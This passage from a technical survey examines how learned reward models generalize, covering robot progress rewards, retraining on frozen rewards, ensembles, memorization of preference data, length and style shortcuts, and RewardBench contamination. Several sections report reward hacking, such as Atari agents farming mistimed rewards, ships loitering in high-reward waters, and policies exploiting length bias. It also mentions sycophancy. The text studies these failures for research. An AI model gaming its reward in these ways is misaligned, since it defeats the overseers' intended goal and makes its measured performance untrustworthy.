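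If a discriminator counts enemies to recognize the level, testing it on expert play from new levels should reveal the problem. Coincidences in the training data, such as spoons that approach from the front, are harder to detect because held-out comparisons from the same source share them.

### Robot reward models that track time

Robotics researchers now build general-purpose reward models, which estimate from a video how well a robot is following a written instruction. Many start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. In principle, one reward model could provide rewards for thousands of tasks, so its performance in unfamiliar settings matters.

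Researchers often train these models on labels that resemble the faulty T-REX labels. They take a video of a successful attempt and label each frame with the fraction of the video that has passed, so frame 25 of 100 gets 0.25. Value-order correlation, a common measure of quality, checks whether the predicted values rise with time in successful videos, so a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a 2026 survey, warns that benchmarks made only of steady, successful demonstrations can't distinguish real progress from elapsed time.

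In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of their model on different kinds of data and tested them on new recordings. They measured value-order correlation and how well each version ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training data | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
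| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking score doubled while the correlation barely changed. Some comparisons paired a normal video with one that ran partly backwards, so later frames did not always show more progress. Liang and colleagues also cut every video to the same number of frames during training, because the model might otherwise have scored attempts by their length.

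The test recordings are unusually independent of the training data. Liang and colleagues observe that developers of earlier large reward models mainly tested them on held-out parts of their own training datasets, with familiar robot arms, camera angles or scenes. Liang's team collected 976 new recordings at three universities, using six kinds of body, including human hands. Three of the six were absent from the team's training data. The full model's value-order correlation was 0.94 on the new recordings and 0.92 on held-out recordings from familiar sources. But this correlation is an insensitive measure, and the team didn't calculate the more informative ranking score for the familiar recordings, so the generalization gap on that score is unknown.

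High scores on successful videos can also hide a failure to notice mistakes. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three robot reward models with human judgments of real attempts. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot only had to pick up and place an object, but on 52% to 62% when it had to use a tool. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, and two of the models kept raising their rewards during the spill. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data. Showing one of the models videos of real failures before it judged new attempts improved its agreement with people.

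Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made up for this shortage with a technique that resembles the use of seed levels. They changed the instructions on successful videos, so that the same recording counted as a success for one task and a failure for another. A model then couldn't get the right answer from the scene alone. They also cut videos short to show partly finished attempts. Their two models ranked first and fourth among 22 on 2,831 real-robot recordings, ahead of much larger general-purpose models.

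Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out recordings predicted the trained policy's success, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. This seems to contradict Tien and colleagues, but the experiments differed in two ways. Lee and colleagues compared reward models at very different stages of training, including one with no training on the task, so accuracy varied widely. Their agents also started from a policy that already imitated demonstrations, which probably kept them closer to the behavior in the reward model's training data.

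### New robots and new surroundings

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates changes of robot from changes of surroundings, which other tests often mix. It includes 2,792 recorded attempts at 35 tasks with two-armed robots. Some used the standard setup, some a different robot, and some the standard robot with different lighting, clutter or scenery. The table shows how well four models separated good outcomes from bad ones, out of 100. ProcVLM and VLAC had access to one demonstration of each task in the standard setup, while the other two had none.

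| Model | Standard setup | Different robot | Different surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| ProcVLM-2B, one demonstration | 83.0 | 84.0 | 72.5 |
| VLAC-8B, one demonstration | 63.6 | 69.2 | 59.2 |

Flora, a specialized reward model, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose one from OpenAI, lost almost no points in new surroundings, but ProcVLM lost more than 10. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of ProcVLM's judgments remained tied to the appearance of the demonstration. The smaller loss of 6.5 points when ProcVLM had no demonstration supports this. ProcVLM still scored higher in the new surroundings with the demonstration (72.5) than without it (55.7).

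Robo-Dopamine, which also receives a demonstration, shows a related weakness. Liu and colleagues changed the instruction, for example by naming a different object, but kept the video and demonstration the same. In more than half of these comparisons, all versions of Robo-Dopamine gave exactly the same reward as they had for the original instruction. They appear to measure how closely the robot follows the demonstration, which works well only when the instruction matches it.

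The benchmark also identifies models whose values rise with elapsed time rather than with progress on the task. TOPReward-32B, which prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete, scored 93.6 on ordinary successful videos but 25.3 on sequences that ran forwards and then backwards. Its values tended to keep rising while the robot's work was being undone. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.5 and 96.2 on the same two tests, so not all current models have this weakness. Recovery from mistakes is harder to judge. Models had to lower their values after an error and then respond correctly to whatever the robot did next, and the best one did this in only 39% of cases.

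### Rewards compared with policies

Rewards should plausibly generalize better than policies. Michaud and colleagues borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but knows where the drive will end. The goal is simpler than the route, and it stays the same when a road is closed.

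The experiments with AIRL fit this argument. Rewards it learned in one maze, on a healthy robot or on 40 levels remained useful after changes that made GAIL's policies fail. Liang and colleagues report something similar for new tasks. They trained a version of Robometer on four groups of simulated robot tasks and used it to train agents from scratch on two tasks from a fifth group. These agents learned two to four times as efficiently as agents that received a reward only for success.

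However, the comparisons with GAIL were uneven because the agents with the learned reward could practice in the new environment, while the GAIL policies had to perform there without practice. This is an advantage of having a reward, since a policy alone gives an agent no feedback to learn from. But the comparisons don't show that a reward network makes fewer mistakes than a policy network on unfamiliar input.

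*RoboScape-R* (2025) makes a more direct but much smaller comparison, using a few example recordings in an unfamiliar simulated scene. A reward module with no training on that scene gave meaningless values. A hand-written rule that read the simulator's internal state still worked, and so did a reward from a world model, which is a network trained on large amounts of data to predict what happens next. Yet only the policy trained with the world model succeeded in the new scene, while the one trained with the hand-written rule failed. A learned reward can therefore generalize as badly as a policy, and a policy can fail to generalize even when its reward remains correct.

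A reward is also harder to get right than a policy in one respect. A policy only has to choose well in the situations it reaches, but an agent in training will search for whatever the reward overvalues, so the reward has to discourage bad behavior the agent hasn't tried yet, such as moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

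## Training a new agent on a frozen reward

When a reward model and a policy train together, each new batch of comparisons can correct the reward model's latest errors. The finished reward model may therefore score the current policy's behavior accurately but be wrong about much other behavior.

Suppose an agent in the corridor game begins by standing against the left-hand wall, because the untrained reward model happens to give a high reward there. A few comparisons correct this, and the agent leaves the wall. Every new clip then shows the agent running, and the reward model keeps changing to separate good runs from slightly better ones. Those changes may raise the reward at the wall again. This won't lower the agent's score, because it no longer goes there, but a new agent starts out near the wall and may stay.

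The retraining test can detect such errors. Researchers freeze the finished reward model, train a new policy on it from scratch, and grade that policy by the ground-truth reward. The environment stays the same, so unfamiliar levels can't explain a drop in the score.

For the same reason, a reward can pass the test and still be wrong. In the seven-square corridor, a new agent trained on the "move right" reward would find the same four moves and get a perfect score. Retraining shows whether a reward works only for the agent trained alongside it, but not whether it works only on that level.

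### Frozen rewards in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran this test in 2018. Their first agents imitated an expert player's demonstrations and then trained for 50 million steps alongside a reward model. A program made the 6,800 comparisons from the game's own score, so they contained no human error. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so the labels covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience.

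For each game, the team froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it. The paper shows the new agents' scores only as bars, so the last column of the table describes them in words.

| Game | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained alongside reward model | New agent on frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 5,170 | 4,100 | No significant gain |
| Breakout | 310 | 85 | No significant gain |
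| Enduro | 1,930 | 1,200 | No significant gain |
| Hero | 106,000 | 35,000 | Much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,640 | 3,000 | Much worse |
| Pong | 11 | 19 | No significant gain |
| Private Eye | 42,500 | 52,000 | Much worse |
| Q\*bert | 21,800 | 14,000 | No significant gain |
| Seaquest | 12,400 | 500 | No significant gain |

A finished reward model did not significantly help a new agent learn in any of the nine games, even though the agent no longer had to wait for the model to improve. The most striking case was Private Eye, where the first agent outscored an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward therefore looked excellent by the usual measure, but a second agent trained on it did not play nearly as well as the first.

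In the three games with large drops, the predicted reward rose during training while the real score fell sharply. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents could exploit the learned rewards' imprecise timing over short stretches. For example, if the model gives its reward slightly before the agent picks up an item, the agent might collect that reward repeatedly by approaching and backing away. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye also award points so rarely that many pairs of clips are ties, which give the reward model little to learn from.

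During joint training, scores sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, but this reward hacking persisted only when the feedback had stopped. The team found this reassuring because ongoing comparisons seemed to close the loopholes. But this also means that the agent's score depended on corrections that the finished reward model did not retain.

The test is less informative where the first agent already performed poorly. In Seaquest, the first agent scored 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the agent trained on the true reward, so a new agent's score could not fall much lower.

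### More practice for the first agent

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make retraining fail. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in the *seals* version with fixed-length episodes. A program labeled 2,000 pairs of clips, 40 in each of 50 rounds, by sampling a preference for each pair from the Bradley-Terry model.

The team varied only how long the first agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round (1 million to 8 million in total). The number of comparisons stayed the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 retraining runs. The new agents used the same RL algorithm and settings as the first.

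With a larger budget, the first agent scored higher, but the new agents trained on the frozen reward scored lower. A researcher who tuned the budget by the first agent's score, the usual measure, would have picked the setting that produced the worst rewards.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips are responsible. In one example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, nearly all the clips showed high-reward behavior, while one from the 1-million-step setting covered the full range from low to high reward more evenly. If, for example, the robot runs well after 5 of the 50 rounds, 1,800 of the 2,000 comparisons are between good runs. If it takes 25 rounds, half the comparisons still involve a robot that stumbles or crawls. A new agent starts by flailing, and needs a reward that distinguishes flailing from a first clumsy step. A reward model that has overfitted to fast running may give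 it almost random guidance.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The team did not, for instance, add clips of clumsy behavior to the high-budget datasets to see whether the new agents recovered. The amount of data may also matter, because Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah reward model ranked policies correctly only with far more comparisons.

The effect also disappeared in a simpler setting, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to walk from one corner to another. More practice improved both the first agent and the new ones until their scores leveled off, and the new ones did slightly better. The learned reward drifted further from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC, but this didn't hurt retraining. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small grid the first agent either finds the best route or fails to explore at all, which makes a gradual decline unlikely.

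### Reward ensembles

Another grid world showed how a learned reward can be wrong in places the first agent seldom visits. A wall with a narrow gap divided its 20 by 20 squares into an "inside" and an "outside" room, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The first agents learned to stay inside, so few clips showed the outside room. The reward network's output for that room was largely arbitrary, and sometimes higher than anywhere inside.

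McKinney and colleagues ran 20 trials. They calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training new agents by trial and error, so a failure of the RL algorithm could not affect the result. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. When the reward was the average of an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as its first agent. The ensemble barely changed the first agents' scores, so the usual measure would have shown almost no benefit.

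Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes in places without data. Suppose the inside room is worth 10 per step, and five networks give some outside square 14, 2, 1, 3 and 0. An agent trained on the first network would head for that square. An agent trained on the average, which is 4, would stay inside.

How much averaging helps depends on how independent the mistakes are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze this for panels of language-model judges. If J judges each have an error variance of σ², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

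σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Five judges with independent errors reduce the variance to a fifth of σ², but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.6σ². At that correlation, adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement among judges can't reveal the errors they share. If all of them overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if the answer were better.

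The networks in an ensemble are likely to share shortcuts. If five networks are trained on data in which the spoon always approaches from the front, all five could reward moving it past the patient's mouth, and their average would then reward it too. Ensembles therefore seem better at correcting the arbitrary outputs in McKinney and colleagues' outside room than errors learned from coincidences in the data.

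Results with language models are mixed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training a policy. A much larger reward model judged the comparisons in place of humans. Averaging the reward models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using the newest one when the models had 70 million parameters, but it helped substantially at 160 million.

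Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, apparently mostly because it provided more data. When Wolf and colleagues drew a mixture from all the rounds but kept the dataset at its original size, the result was only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone, so including examples of early, clumsy behavior seems to have helped only a little.

Their most robust procedure also restarted the policy from the same base model in every round, so the method itself includes a form of retraining. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from the base model. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from earlier damage, even though the reward model had received new comparisons.

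### Repaired rewards

Some learned rewards do pass the retraining test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which starts with a flawed reward written by a person and learns a correction to it from comparisons.

In the traffic task, for example, the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles on a highway. A policy trained on this reward makes self-driving cars block the on-ramp, which keeps other vehicles from merging and slowing traffic. PBRR compares this policy's behavior with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. When the written reward ranks a pair of behaviors correctly, PBRR penalizes any correction. When the ranking is wrong, PBRR favors lowering the reward of the worse behavior over raising that of the better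 one. It then trains a policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

The team cited the failures that McKinney and colleagues reported and checked whether the repaired rewards had the same weakness. They trained new policies with three random seeds on traffic control, insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient, and lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic. The new policies were close to optimal on all three tasks.

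The researchers then let training run for longer than it had during the repair. Performance improved in the pandemic task, held up in the traffic task, and eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for about as many steps as the repair used. This is practical, but it implies that the insulin reward is reliable only under limited optimization. Someone without a ground-truth reward could not directly see when the decline began.

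PBRR differs from McKinney and colleagues' method in two ways that could explain its success. The written reward gives some guidance even where there are no comparisons, and the reference policy keeps adding behavior that the trained policy has abandoned. The second difference fits the suspicion about one-sided clips. PBRR also worked about as well with a randomly initialized reference policy, which suggests that the contrast between the policies matters more than the reference policy's skill. But in a small gridworld, PBRR no longer reached near-optimal performance when the team replaced the written reward with a random network. The team did not run the retraining test on rewards learned from scratch in the same tasks, so it remains unknown how much the written reward and the reference policy each contribute to retraining.

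### Retraining experiments in 2026

A good reward can also be learned alongside a bad policy, so the usual practice of judging the reward by that policy can be misleading. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They froze each reward, trained new agents on it, and measured how often they reached the destination on held-out voyages. With a version of AIRL that adjusts its reward to each ship, the new agents arrived 59% of the time. The policy trained alongside that reward arrived only 4% of the time, less often than random moves (9%).

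A simpler reward, a weighted sum of features such as ice thickness and distance, did worse. New agents trained on it reached up to 38.5% of their destinations, but their success rate fell to 17.5% as they learned to loiter in high-reward waters. Yet this reward had produced the most realistic routes when the team calculated them directly. Agents trained on the reward that best predicted the ships' next moves reached an average of 35% of their destinations, with large differences between runs. Nobody knows the captains' true preferences, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues could not grade the agents by them, and an agent that reached port by a roundabout or dangerous route still counted as a success.

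A single success rate can also hide other damage. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) took robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations and trained them further on frozen visual reward models, including Liang and colleagues' Robometer. The robot had to open a cabinet's middle drawer. Training on Robometer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of wrongly opening the upper drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the true task signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

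Most failed attempts made little progress and got low scores from Robometer, but opening any drawer looked like progress. Training therefore replaced fumbling with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer had not ranked wrong drawers clearly above right ones. On a physical robot, the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. Luo and colleagues largely removed the effect by re-rendering the images with the other objects in their original places before scoring them, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward.

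Language-model researchers run similar comparisons, usually starting from a pretrained policy. In *EnGRICH* (2026), four policies start from the same model and differ only in the frozen reward model that trains them, and evaluators unrelated to those reward models grade the results. The length of training can change which reward model appears better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy learned from a specially trained judge, a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. The policy's rating peaked at 803 on an Elo scale, then fell to 501. At that point, a policy that learned from the same kind of judge without the special training was rated 542.

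Such a decline isn't inevitable. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a network that estimates whether an answer is correct and used it as the reward. In the runs that trained normally, the network's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 training steps. Policies rewarded with its exact score still got worse late in training, as their answers drifted in length, exploiting a remaining bias in the score. Converting the score to pass or fail kept training steady, apparently because small differences in length no longer raised the reward.

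## What language-model reward models memorize from preference data

A chatbot's reward model scores answers to prompts, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. The fixed setting is the dataset rather than a game level, with its particular prompts, the language models that wrote the answers, and the people who judged them. A reward model can do well on the dataset by recalling individual pairs or by relying on shortcuts.

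Length is the best-known example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on this data turned that mild tendency into a strong correlation between length and reward.

### Counterfactual memorization

A correct ranking of a training pair doesn't prove that the reward model memorized it, because the model might have ranked the pair correctly anyway. Counterfactual memorization (CM) measures how much difference training on the pair makes. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied it to reward models, apparently for the first time:

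CM = P(correct ranking, pair in training) − P(correct ranking, pair held out)

Each probability is an average over several reward models trained on different parts of the same dataset.

Suppose a user asks whether a tomato is a fruit and prefers the answer "Yes" to a three-paragraph botanical explanation. Reward models trained on this pair score the short answer 2.2 points above the long one, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 0.90 probability that the user prefers the short answer. Models trained without the pair score the short answer 1.1 points below the long one, for a probability of 0.25. The CM is the difference, 0.65, so the models learned this pair as an exception. For a pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92, which the models predict correctly even without training on it, the CM is only 0.03. The CM would also be close to zero if the models predicted the wrong preference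 either way, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, so Verhoeven and colleagues examined both probabilities as well as the difference.

The preference data came from two datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries. At the start of each conversation, people rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models. In later turns, they compared two answers from the model they had rated highest. The English part of COMMUNITY has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. A single Llama model wrote all the answers, and people only picked the best of four.

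For each dataset, the team trained 25 reward models from the same 1-billion-parameter language model, each on a different subset of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets. The team split the data by user, so a reward model that hadn't trained on a pair also hadn't trained on other choices by the same person, which could have taught it that person's tastes.

Most pairs had high probabilities on both measures, and pairs with a high CM were rare. This weakens the claim that reward models simply memorize their data. The team also deliberately encouraged memorization by training for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for COMMUNITY. Accuracy then fell to 63% and 69%, so the extra memorization reduced it only slightly on average. Even the peak figures are modest, since guessing gives 50%.

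### Which pairs the models memorized

To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described every answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and dominant emotion. They added what the datasets recorded about users and models, then trained a small network to predict each pair's probabilities and CM from the differences between its two answers. These features explained 39% of the variation in CM in PRISM and about a third in COMMUNITY.

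The table shows how strongly four groups of features influenced the predictions for PRISM. Larger numbers mean more influence.

| Feature group | Pair in training | Pair held out |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Gap between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Complying, refusing and similar behavior | 0.12 | 0.25 |

When a user rated two answers far apart, such as 95 and 10, the reward models ranked the pair very confidently if they had trained on it, but a large rating gap, or margin, helped little when the pair was new. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think a good reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and memorize only close or controversial ones.

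That criticism is somewhat too strong. On PRISM, the training formula included the margin, which explicitly trained the models to treat pairs with large margins differently. COMMUNITY's formula didn't include the margin, which was still the strongest predictor there. But the team had to estimate it from cases in which several people judged the same answers. If those people disagreed, no reward model could match all their choices, which by itself lowers training accuracy on pairs with small margins. A large margin also shows only that the choice was easy for the user, and the same choice may not have been easy for a small language model.

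The evidence on model identity is stronger. The reward models' input did not include which of PRISM's 21 language models had written an answer, but they could infer it from the style, and they consistently scored some models' answers above others'. People had similar preferences among the models, so this shortcut often gives the right ranking within PRISM. It fails when a usually weaker model writes the better answer. In the training data, the reward models were only moderately less accurate on such pairs than on other pairs, but the gap was much larger on new data.

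COMMUNITY has only one answering model, so the reward models could not use this shortcut. On this dataset, they did much worse on held-out pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Almost all these users came from a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and they treat the effect as an artifact of recruitment. But education and recruitment round overlap almost completely, so these users may also have had different preferences that the reward models failed to learn from everyone else.

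Ordinary held-out pairs come from the same models and kinds of people as the training pairs, so Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire groups of users or all the answers from certain models.

Unlike the margin, length and compliance had more influence on new pairs. The reward models did well on new pairs when the preferred answer was longer or more complex, or when it did what the user asked and the other answer didn't. They had to memorize pairs in which the user preferred a shorter answer or a refusal. In a second analysis, the preferred answers in the most strongly memorized PRISM pairs were typically brief, sometimes a single word, like the "Yes" in the tomato example.

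That analysis also makes it less reassuring that the models ranked many pairs well without training on them. In PRISM, the preferred answers in those pairs tended to be long, neutral and fully compliant, so some of the models' success on new pairs may come from the same rules of thumb that fail on the exceptions.

All these findings are associations, and the held-out probabilities are noisy. If individual models' probabilities for a pair vary by about 0.2, an average over five models is uncertain by about 0.09 (0.2 / √5), compared with 0.04 for 20. The team repeated the PRISM experiment with fewer subsets and a larger, 3-billion-parameter model, which is still smaller than most leading reward models. It memorized slightly more, but the same features mattered.

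### Shortcuts on unfamiliar questions

In an earlier paper, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model to judge which of two answers follows an instruction better, then tested it on a different kind of instruction. They built 69 such shifts between training and test instructions.

After training on programming problems, the reward model was 84% accurate on questions about US history, but only 42% accurate when the instructions were to give wrong answers, because it often still favored the right ones. After training on ordinary instructions, it also tended to favor disobedient answers when the prompt included an offer of $100 for disobeying.

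Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a simple rule: pick the answer that the original language model found more predictable. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%, so its choices resembled the rule more than they resembled following instructions. It may not have learned to favor predictability itself, because its mistakes matched the rule's only slightly more often when the rule had worked well on the training data. The researchers suggest that it picked up traits common in internet text, such as helpfulness or agreeableness.

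One of their experiments also anticipated the finding about length. The better answer was always the shorter one in the training data and the longer one in the test. For most shifts, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution completely changed the reward model's behavior. Here, it kept preferring short answers even when 10% of the training examples favored the longer answer. Its training error still fell almost to zero, so it had fitted these exceptions too, and Clymer and colleagues suspected that it had memorized them.

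The benchmark contains the 15 hardest shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy when training and test examples were of the same kind. On the shifts, it improved on the predictability rule by only 4 points out of a possible 48, after adjustment for the model's capabilities. The best of the seven methods gained 12 points but was still close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

Newer reward models have different shortcuts, partly because developers selected training data to counter the old ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math. They compared wrong answers with correct ones of similar length, then with padded versions of the correct answers that averaged 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models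 ranked the correct answer lower when it was padded. Across a wider set of questions, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty.

Formatting can have a larger effect than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models that judge answers preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%.

The model-identity shortcut also appears outside PRISM. *CHARM* (2025) compared five popular reward models with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, and found that the reward models gave some language models unjustifiably high scores. Fein and colleagues likewise found that rewards depended on how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's style. They reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing the direction in the reward model's internal activity that tracked each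 feature. This simple correction didn't work well for model style or for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

### Removing shortcuts during training

Other methods change how much each training pair counts. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the preferred answer to change only superficial features such as formatting, wordiness or tone. If the reward changes a lot, the reward model is probably relying on those features, so the method gives the pair less weight.

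Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 points above the rejected one, and its rewritten version scores 1.7 points above it. The shift is 0.3, so the pair gets a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the rewrite instead scores 0.1 below the rejected answer, the shift is 2.1 and the ranking flips, which adds a further penalty. The weight then falls to its minimum of 0.1.

DynaCF recalculates these weights throughout training, because a reward model's shortcuts develop as it learns. When the team calculated them only once, before training, the reward model did worse than one trained without them.

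Wang and colleagues estimate how each of 74,508 training pairs affects the reward model's errors on RM-Bench, a public test that presents correct and incorrect answers in several styles. They then weight the pairs to reduce the model's dependence on style and retrain it. About 5% of the pairs get negative weights, and the method swaps the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in percent. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct in the easy pairs and incorrect in the hard pairs.

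| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Wang and colleagues' weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

DynaCF raised accuracy on the hard pairs with almost no loss on the easy ones. It also raised accuracy when both answers had the same style, which suggests that the reward models became better at judging content. But on the hard pairs, the smaller model only rose from below chance to exactly chance, and the larger one stayed close to chance. On RewardBench 2, a separate test, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one gained 0.1.

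Wang and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 14.2 points on the hard pairs but lowered it by 14.0 on the easy ones. The reward model depended less on style, but it was no better overall at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The loss was worst on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where a good answer is usually longer than a refusal. Accuracy on the easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The method used RM-Bench to set the weights, so the hard-pair gain is not a held-out result. The team also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the method's settings, and accuracy on that benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

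Correcting one shortcut can also make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small chatbot on a frozen reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every word fragment in its answers. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 fragments, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that cautious phrases make answers longer, and reward models already tend to favor confident answers.

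Testing on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can get identical results on every such test and still help one policy and harm another, depending on which language model training starts from. To tell whether a correction helps or harms, researchers have to train policies on the original and corrected rewards, then compare the policies' true quality and their use of other known shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported all this evidence.

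## Rebuilt test sets for language-model reward models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a fixed, public set of answers. RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first benchmark of this kind and became the standard one. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a better ("chosen") answer and a worse ("rejected") answer. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The items cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning (math and code).

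Anyone can download the test items and their labels, which makes results easy to check. But a score can rise without any improvement in the reward model's judgment. The simplest way is contamination, in which test prompts end up in the training data. The training data can also come from the same sources as the test, such as the same prompt collections or answering models, so that shortcuts learned in training still work on the test.

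Developers can also train many versions and publish the one that scores best. Suppose a developer trains 20 reward models, each with a true accuracy of 90% on such pairs. On a test of 2,985 pairs, chance typically shifts a score by about half a percentage point. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91%, and the extra point will disappear on new pairs.

### The Skywork overlap

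In October 2024, a reward model from the company Skywork AI led the RewardBench leaderboard. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes training it on only about 80,000 preference pairs, all from public datasets. Lambert then reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that his script had found 673 RewardBench prompts, about 23% of the test, that shared a run of seven or more words with prompts in those pairs. Of those 673 prompts, 530 were math or coding problems.

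Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its makers gave the language model Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template, and the model generated a question that a user might ask. Some of these questions were nearly identical to RewardBench prompts, including a request to play a kind of Twenty Questions about the user's personality. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts. Some RewardBench prompts came from a collection that drew on Alpaca, a popular training dataset, so the overlap seems to have been accidental.

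Skywork removed 4,957 pairs and recommended the cleaned data to anyone evaluating on RewardBench. The table shows the overlap before and after the removal, and the scores of reward models trained on each version of the data. The last two rows give scores on RewardBench 2, a later test with mostly new prompts.

| | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts that match RewardBench | 5,402 | 445 |
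| RewardBench prompts with a match | 673 | 460 |
| RewardBench, 8-billion-parameter model | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench, 27-billion-parameter model | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| RewardBench 2, 8-billion-parameter model | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench 2, 27-billion-parameter model | 75.8 | 75.3 |

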